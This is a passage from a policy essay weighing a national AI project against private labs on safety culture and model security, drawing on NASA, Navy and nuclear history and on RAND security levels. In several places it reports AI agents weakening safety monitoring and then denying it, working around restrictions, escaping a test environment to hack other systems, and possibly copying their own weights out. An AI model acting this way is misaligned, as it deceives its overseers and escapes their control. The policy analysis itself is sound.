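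Under this arrangement, only a small part of the money would go through cost-plus contracts. Suppose a project spends $50 billion a year on computing at market prices and $10 billion on research under cost-plus contracts. If the research costs 50% more than planned, the total rises by $5 billion, or about 8%. The same overrun on a launch tower built entirely under a cost-plus contract would raise the total by 50%.

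The weak point is that researchers decide how much computing they need. A team with no reason to economize may ask for another 100,000 chips instead of thinking harder about its experiment, and the project will then overspend on computing even if it buys every chip at a fair price. Private labs handle the same problem by limiting each team's share of the chips. A government project could do that too, if its director could refuse requests and Congress didn't reward the teams that used up their share first.

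## Would it have a better safety culture than private labs?

The best reason to accept a slower AI project is that it might be safer. Safety culture is an organization's habits of noticing, reporting and acting on danger when doing so takes time or money. A government project that had absorbed the leading labs would have no domestic rivals and no need to make a profit, so its director could delay a training run for as long as the researchers thought necessary.

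The usual reply is that governments race too. A president may have promised a date, an agency's prestige may depend on meeting that date, and rivalry between states can be at least as intense as rivalry between companies. NASA is a good test case because it has never had to make a profit and outsiders have studied its worst accidents in detail.

### Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

On January 27, 1967, three astronauts died in a fire inside their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen and left a lot of flammable material inside, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. After the fire, engineers redesigned the hatch and changed the materials and the air supply, and no crew flew for 20 months. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline, which suggests that it could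 have been more careful before the fire without missing it.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found damaged rings after earlier flights. Some of the worst damage followed the coldest launch, when the joints were at 53°F. The evening before Challenger's launch, with a freezing night forecast, the engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument.

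A contractor whose costs are reimbursed can still be afraid to give its customer bad news. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position on the launch "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was working under a cost-plus contract with an incentive fee, so it had little to gain from skimping on the booster seals. But it wanted to keep NASA's business, and NASA had begun to consider a second supplier.

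NASA's managers were under pressure because the agency had promised Congress cheap, routine flights. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, managers took this as evidence that the design could tolerate the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance.

Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, killing another seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had knocked a hole in the wing. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a repair problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military cameras or satellites. Managers didn't pursue the pictures, and canceled one request that had already reached the military.

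The board that investigated the Columbia accident blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Managers were also working toward a February 2004 launch that would complete the American core of the space station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. The staff who checked the shuttle's safety depended on the shuttle program for their budget.

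After each disaster, NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two years. Few companies could stop selling their main product for that long, so the claim that a state is freer to wait is partly true, but NASA stopped for that long only after people had died.

### Starliner

NASA's most recent inquiry of this kind concerns Starliner, the capsule that Boeing is developing at a fixed price. Its first test flight, in December 2019, failed to reach the space station because of a timing error in its software. In 2021, 13 of its 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut before a planned launch, and when the capsule flew in May 2022, three thrusters failed. Aerospace America reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, admitted to reporters that NASA and Boeing often stopped investigating these problems before they reached the root cause.

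NASA launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in Starliner on June 5, 2024. As they approached the station, more thrusters failed, and they briefly could not fully control the capsule's movement before they recovered and docked. NASA brought the capsule back without a crew that September. Wilmore and Williams had expected to be away for 8 to 14 days, but they came home in a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025.

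NASA released its investigators' report on February 19, 2026. It describes hardware failures, inadequate testing, and mistakes by leaders at both Boeing and NASA. Isaacman thought the leadership failures were worse than the technical ones. In a letter to staff, he wrote that NASA's "limited-touch" supervision had left it without the knowledge it needed to certify a spacecraft to carry people (NASASpaceflight, 2026). The propulsion system had been operating outside the range Boeing had tested.

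Light supervision was also one of NASA's explanations for why Falcon 9 cost so little, so commercial contracts may have saved money partly by reducing safety. But SpaceX built Dragon under the same program and has flown astronauts on it regularly since 2020. Light supervision seems to work when the contractor is good, but it makes a struggling contractor harder to detect. Economists would expect fixed-price contracts to put safety at risk, since a supplier that keeps the savings has reason to cut any quality the contract doesn't specify.

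NASA's wish to keep two providers also affected its engineering decisions. The agency planned more than thirty launch attempts for the crewed flight, and the repeated delays wore people out. The Space Review quotes Isaacman as saying that witnesses often said they believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures* reports that staff from outside Boeing and the program felt excluded from discussions, and that some thought the astronauts' safety was not central enough.

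This complicates the case for rival suppliers. NASA wanted a second capsule in case the first one failed, and that gave its managers a reason to overlook the second one's faults. But the policy also worked as intended, because another company's capsule could bring the astronauts home.

NASA was slow to acknowledge how serious the Starliner flight had been. Its rules define a Type A mishap, the highest category, as one that costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected loss of control. The flight cost about $200 million more than planned, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA took 20 months to declare a mishap, partly because people worried about the program's reputation, and it first let the program investigate itself. Challenger and Columbia were also Type A mishaps, but Isaacman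 pointed out that being in the same category doesn't make the Starliner flight comparable to them.

NASA deserves some credit for publishing a 311-page report that criticizes its own leaders. Publishing it may have been easier because Isaacman had taken office only two months earlier and had no past decisions to defend. The agency also got the most important decision right in 2024, when it refused to bring the astronauts home in Starliner despite the embarrassment to Boeing and itself.

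The inspector general's June 2026 audit also blamed overconfidence. Because Boeing had reused hardware from older spacecraft, NASA trusted the design too much and accepted unrealistic schedules, which created pressure, according to *NASA IG cites overconfidence and unrealistic schedules for Starliner woes* (2026). Howell reported that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March. Starliner won't carry astronauts again until 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

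### The lunar landers

NASA may be taking similar risks with the landers for its Moon program, even though their contracts have controlled costs well. In March 2026, NASA OIG found gaps in the program's testing and in its analysis of how a crew might survive an accident. If a lander failed catastrophically, NASA could not rescue the astronauts from space or the lunar surface. Apollo's crews couldn't have been rescued either, so the lack of a rescue option doesn't show that standards have fallen.

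The testing gaps are more worrying. Each company must land an uncrewed vehicle first, but that vehicle doesn't need life support or airlocks. SpaceX can also leave out the elevator that will carry astronauts 115 feet down to the surface, although a crew would have no other way back up if it broke, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). NASA officials said they had weighed risk, cost and schedule carefully before leaving out life support. But the test won't show how lunar dust, which caused trouble for Apollo, affects those systems.

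NASA and SpaceX also disagree about whether astronauts will be able to fly the lander by hand, as NASA requires. The auditors fear that SpaceX might ask for a waiver to stay on schedule. NASA granted one for the Dragon capsule, but SpaceX had flown a cargo version for years before Dragon carried people.

In February 2026, NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing, which should help. But it still hopes to land astronauts in 2028, so it will have little time to fix any problems found during the test.

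### Reactors and submarines

The board that investigated the Columbia shuttle disaster compared NASA with organizations that managed similar dangers better, including two in the US Navy. It didn't conclude that governments are bad at safety.

In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and the crew had then been unable to bring the submarine back up. Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to prevent flooding and make sure a flooded submarine can surface. The Navy had lost 16 submarines in accidents over the previous 48 years, and since then it has lost only the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without having been through full SUBSAFE certification.

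SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out or help a submarine surface, so it can practically be very strict about them. A shipyard must produce physical evidence for each part, such as a test result or an X-ray of a weld, and can't rely on an engineer's confidence. Auditors check the shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters, and annual training reminds staff of the loss of the Thresher.

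The program also divides authority. A manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule, but a separate group of engineers sets the technical standards, and a third office checks that everyone has followed them. The manager can't waive a standard to save time, and may choose only among options the engineers have already accepted. At NASA, the managers who wanted to launch could decide whether the engineers' objections were good enough.

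The Navy's reactor program has operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran it for over 30 years, and its directors now serve eight-year terms, so they are usually still in charge when the results of their decisions appear. One office is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal, and its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report even small problems directly to headquarters. When nobody disagrees with a recommendation, managers are expected to look for arguments against it. The program has also used the Challenger accident to train its staff.

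These government programs rely heavily on contractors, many of them paid on a cost-plus basis, so the contracts can't explain why the Navy did so much better than NASA. It seems to have mattered more that, in the Navy, people with no responsibility for the schedule had the knowledge and authority to refuse.

A frontier AI project could copy that division of authority, but copying the standards would be much harder. Engineers know what makes a weld fail, but nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to be sure it will behave safely in new situations. The Navy also changes its designs slowly, whereas AI researchers might have to write new standards for every model.

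Strict rules can also miss fraud. A foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about 30 years before the Navy learned of it in 2017. No submarine is known to have failed as a result.

### Do public bodies obey safety rules better?

Comparing many public and private organizations that do the same job under the same rules helps show how public ownership usually affects safety, which famous accidents and successes can't. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) made this comparison for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the US Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 larger water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for factors such as facility size, past violations, local incomes and state.

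| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% more likely | yes |
| Serious breach of clean-air rules | 20% more likely | yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air breach | 1% less likely | no |
| Fine for a clean-air breach | 20% less likely | yes |
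| Formal action over drinking water | 3% less likely | no |

The largest difference was in monitoring violations, such as failing to take water samples on time or to tell the public about a problem. This is the most useful result for AI, because testing and reporting depend more on management than on the quality of the local river. The absolute differences are modest. A public utility had about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one. The clean-air result was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter.

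They attribute the difference to politics. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade elected officials to raise taxes or fees. Punishment is also less of a threat to public bodies. A fine on a city utility takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly close the Navy. Public bodies can also get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and then Congress exempted the dam.

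Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, some of which may have been short of money in ways the controls missed. A national AI project would have far more money but would be even harder to punish. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that privatization could be a solution but not the only one. Governments could also give public bodies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

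A second study addresses the fear that companies will cut corners when they have to compete. Around 2000, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at those reactors with that at reactors that stayed with utilities. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

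The study compares something like cost-plus with a market price, because regulators had let the utilities that sold the reactors charge customers for their costs plus a return. It isn't a test of public versus private ownership, since most of the sellers were already private companies. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their reactors better because a reactor that is shut down earns nothing.

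The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was not significant. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019). Even by Lei and Tsai's results, competition didn't make the reactors less safe.

Hausman also warns that her result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down a dangerous plant, and that it provides little direct evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. AI labs have no such regulator. A lab also loses money when its product stops working, but a model can be dangerous while still working well for paying customers.

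### When the promoter is also the regulator

The United States once had a single agency both promote and regulate a dangerous technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the nuclear program the Army had built during the war. In 1954, Congress told the commission both to help start a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. *Book Review: Safe Enough?* calls this a "dual mandate".

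The two jobs came into conflict. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lost his job in 1973 after pressing for more attention to safety. He later wrote that a powerful congressman had told him it might be time to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety.

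Congress abolished the commission in 1974. Regulation of civilian reactors went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose first members took office in January 1975, according to an American Nuclear Society history. The job of promoting nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The commission had been even less careful where it was both operator and regulator. In December 1949 it deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine from its plutonium plant at Hanford so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. That was hundreds of times as much radioactive iodine as escaped in the Three Mile Island accident. People living downwind didn't find out until 1986. The plant had no competitor and didn't need to make a profit, but rivalry with the Soviet Union and secrecy were enough to make officials put other people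 at risk.

The Department of Energy still regulates safety at most of its own nuclear sites. If it ran a frontier AI project, it would probably start out regulating that project's safety too, unless Congress gave the job to someone else.

### What the private labs did in 2026

Both sides can cite the private labs' recent record. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent broke into an Australian health insurance portal, and the Australian government learned of it only months later. On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

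OpenAI also paused some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that staff must make an evidence-based case for a model's safety.

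Nine days after the second pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported that all three fear the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way, as staff at Oak Ridge may have after Weinberg left.

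Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November, critics cited that decision in a public statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

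Counts of disclosed incidents are hard to compare because a lab that looks harder for problems and publishes more of them will appear more dangerous. Both companies took less time to disclose their problems than NASA took to classify the Starliner flight correctly. OpenAI's pauses also show that a company with strong rivals can stop before anyone dies, although each pause lasted two weeks or less. Aschenbrenner wanted a single national project partly so that it could stop for three months. No private lab is known to have stopped for that long, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals don't.

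### Would one project end the race?

A mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) shows why rivalry might make AI more dangerous. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose that every team knows the others' skill and would rather risk disaster than lose. A team that is behind will then cut its safety to zero if that gives it a chance. The leader can stay ahead only if

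s < (leader's skill) − (nearest rival's skill)

So the leader can choose a safety level only about as high as its lead over the nearest rival. If it is 0.1 ahead of another American lab and 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese lab, it will choose a safety level of about 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the American labs merge, the lead over the nearest rival becomes 0.3 and the chance falls to 70%. But if China responds by merging its own labs and closes the gap to 0.1, the chance returns to 90%. These numbers are invented, and real labs are clearly less reckless, since OpenAI paused. But the example shows that a merger makes caution easier only if it increases the lead over whoever is still racing.

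Forethought doubts that a merger would reliably do this. It expects less racing among Western companies but an unclear effect on racing with China. It adds that slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder for a project created to beat China, even with a larger lead. NASA had a similar problem with Starliner, when managers believed they could succeed only by launching.

Competition can improve safety too. Labs look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals. Customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell which one it is. A single project would not face these pressures, and its teams might still compete for chips and approval.

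Labs could get some of the benefits of merging without a merger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how they could test one another's models, share reports of near-misses and agree to pause together if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025. But labs worry that antitrust authorities might treat such agreements as collusion, especially a pause, because it restricts output. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what was allowed. Felstead proposes new guidance or a legal exemption, which would be far cheaper than taking over the industry. Neither would help with a lab that refused to join, however, whereas a government project that controlled all the chips could stop every domestic lab.

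### Seven safety features for a national project

If a government created a single project, its safety would depend heavily on the rules it adopted at the start. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for such a project.

1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
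2. **Pause protocols.** Either technical staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency. Each new stage begins only after the team has made a positive case that it is safe.
3. **Board oversight.** A board of technical experts has the legal power to refuse training runs, and also to refuse wider permissions for existing models.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
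5. **A geopolitics division.** Specialists follow other countries' progress and prepare for events such as a stolen model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into the chips.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how much authority AI systems can have over the project's own research, and the project plans how to use them for safety work.

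In 2025, private labs' own policies already called for new safety tests when effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better methods, had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting a system that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

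The first four features address failures that investigators found at NASA. A dissent channel might have carried the Thiokol engineers' warning to the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger. Requiring a positive case for safety would put the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe, as the Columbia board wanted. Separating the people who manage risks from the people who measure them is close to what the Navy does with submarines.

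Better channels wouldn't have been enough for Starliner, where the disagreements were known and leaders failed to step in. In a case like that, the board's power to refuse would matter most, but only if members could use it without losing their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to put the board's authority into law. Long fixed terms, like those of the Navy's reactor directors, would make it safer for members to refuse. Congress would probably have to settle this before the project began, because a director already trying to beat China would have little reason to ask for a board that could stop the work.

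## Would it protect its models and secrets better?

Aschenbrenner's case for a national project depends heavily on the claim that no company can keep foreign spies out. The most valuable thing they could steal is a finished model's weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of an enormous training run for almost nothing, and can use the model without safeguards or monitoring. Training methods are also valuable, because a rival with enough chips can use them to build its own models and keep improving them. A national project would also want to hide its plans, such as when it expects a dangerous new ability and what it would do if China developed it first.

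The possible thieves include amateurs, criminal gangs, disgruntled employees and foreign intelligence services. Hastings-Woodhouse adds the model itself, which might copy its own weights to outside computers before training is complete. This is less far-fetched now than when she wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had left a test environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the models also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

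### Five levels of security

The usual standard for judging model security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined the security level (SL) needed to stop each of five kinds of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
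|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | standard commercial security products, logins with more than a password |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
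| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely separate network, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

The speed limit at SL4 works because weights are large. The time needed to smuggle them out is

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the outgoing connection

A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying it would take about 230 days, which gives security staff a good chance to notice, and the connection could still send out roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. RAND's experts disagreed about limiting transfer speeds this way, and some thought it would badly hamper legitimate use without stopping anyone.

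Training methods are much harder to protect, because a small leak can reveal one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. Its main remedy is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only the part of the work they need to know.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously slow down the best state hackers. IFP has since proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, and a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists for data centers. No lab or agency is publicly known to run a frontier model at that level.

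### Where the private labs stand

In September 2024, no AI company met SL3, the security level meant for criminals and insiders, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly SL3 by mid-2026. That would be good progress in under two years, but both are outsiders' estimates and neither is based on an audit. Even if the later estimate is right, the labs still can't expect to stop an attack by a state.

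The evidence on AI labs' security is mixed. Anthropic has described letting only approved software run on its machines, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits the speed of outgoing data, although not yet in hardware. But a security researcher said in an undated talk, *Security*, that model weights are sometimes still stored on lab researchers' laptops. A lab that allows this doesn't meet SL2.

Few labs have promised much better security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares their policies and reports that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its model weights from theft by states. The post says this isn't credible without a more detailed plan.

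Attackers are improving too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress for an association of leading AI developers, Meserole (2026) says that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents in their operations, from scouting a target to taking its data. A lab that stays at SL3 may therefore become easier to steal from.

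### What a state could add

A government can vet people more thoroughly than a company can. Investigators can examine an applicant's debts, foreign contacts and criminal record, and keep checking after hiring. US law bars most private employers from using lie detector tests, but intelligence agencies use them routinely. It is doubtful that those tests catch spies, but background checks probably deter some people from applying.

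Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign service is planning an attack, or see the same hackers at work elsewhere. They can't easily pass such information on to a company whose security staff lack clearances. A state can also put armed guards around a data center and classify a training method, so that leaking it becomes a much more serious crime.

A government project could also protect its models by doing without customers. RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online around the clock, which makes them hard to isolate. A state that didn't sell access could disconnect its models from the internet. This would also prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Meserole warns that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and the rival doesn't need access to the weights.

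Keeping computers off the internet doesn't guarantee their security. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 even though their control systems weren't online. Someone probably carried it in on a USB drive.

### The government's record

The US government has had most of these advantages for decades and has still lost some of its most important secrets.

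| Loss | How it happened | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | insiders | the design of the plutonium bomb |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 2013 | insider employed by a contractor | up to 1.5 million documents, by a congressional committee's count |
| Federal personnel office, 2014–15 | network intrusion with a contractor's stolen login | background-check records on 21.5 million people |
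| CIA, 2016 | insider on the agency's staff | a large collection of hacking tools |
| NSA, leaked from 2016 | never publicly explained | hacking tools that criminals and other states then used |

At least three people at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, the most damaging, was a German refugee who came with the British team, and Groves had accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American one and was tested in August 1949, when US intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Berg and Ho think the United States could gain about as much time by merging its AI labs and spending on an Apollo scale.

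The weapons laboratories still had security problems fifty years later. In 1999, after reports that China had obtained warhead secrets, President Clinton asked his intelligence advisory board to review the laboratories' security. The board's report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, praised the research but blamed the security failures on managerial neglect and "a culture of arrogance" at both the Energy Department's headquarters and the contractor-operated laboratories. Congress responded by creating a semi-independent agency, the NNSA, to run the weapons program. But in 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of a weapons plant in Oak Ridge and reached the building that holds its weapons-grade uranium.

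Edward Snowden had passed the government's background checks before he took the NSA documents in 2013. The records from such checks can also be stolen, as happened when hackers whom US officials linked to China took files from the government's personnel office. The files described the debts, drug use and foreign contacts of people trusted with secrets. A foreign intelligence service would want to know these things before approaching someone on an AI project.

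The CIA case most closely resembles what might go wrong in a hurried AI project. Joshua Schulte, a software engineer, stole the tools from the unit that built them. The agency's own inquiry found that the unit had cared more about building new tools than securing them, and that staff shared administrator passwords. The CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material a year later.

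The loss of the NSA's tools did the most visible harm. Attackers built one of them into both WannaCry and NotPetya. By RAND's figures, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage.

Classified networks also have ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found some in a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). It wasn't clear whether an attacker could have exploited them immediately (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*). The government was right to run the test, because it is better to learn about the flaws this way than from an intruder.

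The government has also kept some large secrets. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft flew for seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988. Lockheed, a private company, built the plane under government security rules, so good secrecy doesn't require the state to employ the engineers.

### The companies' record

An insider also committed the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began taking thousands of pages of confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese company was courting him. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets about the chips and supercomputers Google uses to train models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. A jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage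 counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant or knew that the theft would help China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

A former Google engineer was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison for stealing AI trade secrets (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Schulte, who worked for the CIA, got 40 years, although that sentence also covered unrelated crimes. An AI engineer tempted to sell secrets currently risks a much shorter sentence than a CIA employee does.

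The division between government and company isn't always clear, because an insider at a company can steal secrets that matter mainly to the state. Chenguang Gong took more than 3,600 files from the private research company near Los Angeles where he worked, including technology for detecting nuclear missile launches that the company had developed for the US government. He received a 46-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles.

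Two capable models have leaked, both through outsiders who had permission to use the weights. In 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Neither company was trying to guard its weights as closely as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

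In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about the company's technology. In March 2026, a badly configured website system at Anthropic revealed the existence of its Mythos model early, and the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool. In April, unauthorized users reached Mythos itself through a contractor's access, on the same day Anthropic announced that it was restricting the model because of its hacking ability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as probably the most significant of the Anthropic incidents. The users could run the model but aren't known to have copied its weights.

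Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In early October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Later that month they got in again through one of its cloud providers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A government project could easily have the same problem. In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials by breaking into Microsoft's cloud, where the government kept it.

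No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, but this is only weak evidence that such weights are secure.

### Why counting breaches misleads

It is tempting to compare the two records and decide that companies are safer, since they have lost less. But the number of thefts the public hears about depends on four things:

known thefts = attempts × chance of success × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

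Suppose two organizations each suffer ten thefts. The first detects eight and discloses four. The second detects three and discloses one. Judged by public reports, the second looks four times as safe, even though it lost just as much and is worse at detecting thefts.

Attempted thefts and their disclosure differ greatly between government and industry. Foreign services have been trying to steal US government secrets for more than eighty years, while frontier labs have been an obvious target for only a few. Companies generally have to tell customers when hackers take their personal data, but they have less duty to announce the loss of a training method. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, which learned about it from the New York Times more than a year later. Governments can be even slower to disclose thefts. Hall's spying became public only in the 1990s, about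 fifty years later.

Criminals often reveal themselves by demanding money, and embarrassing mistakes tend to get noticed online, so both are probably overrepresented in what we know about the labs' security. Spies try to stay hidden, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the absence of a known theft by China is weak evidence that there hasn't been one. But that secrecy doesn't justify how confidently *America's Superintelligence Project* assumes that every lab has been penetrated.

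### One large target or several smaller ones?

According to Forethought, merging the labs into one project would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. The project would also have more money for security than any single lab, and closer help from the intelligence agencies. But it would be a more attractive target, so foreign services might attack it harder and sooner, before its defenses were ready.

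A simple calculation shows how these effects trade off. Suppose that each of five labs has a 10% chance of losing its best model to China in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

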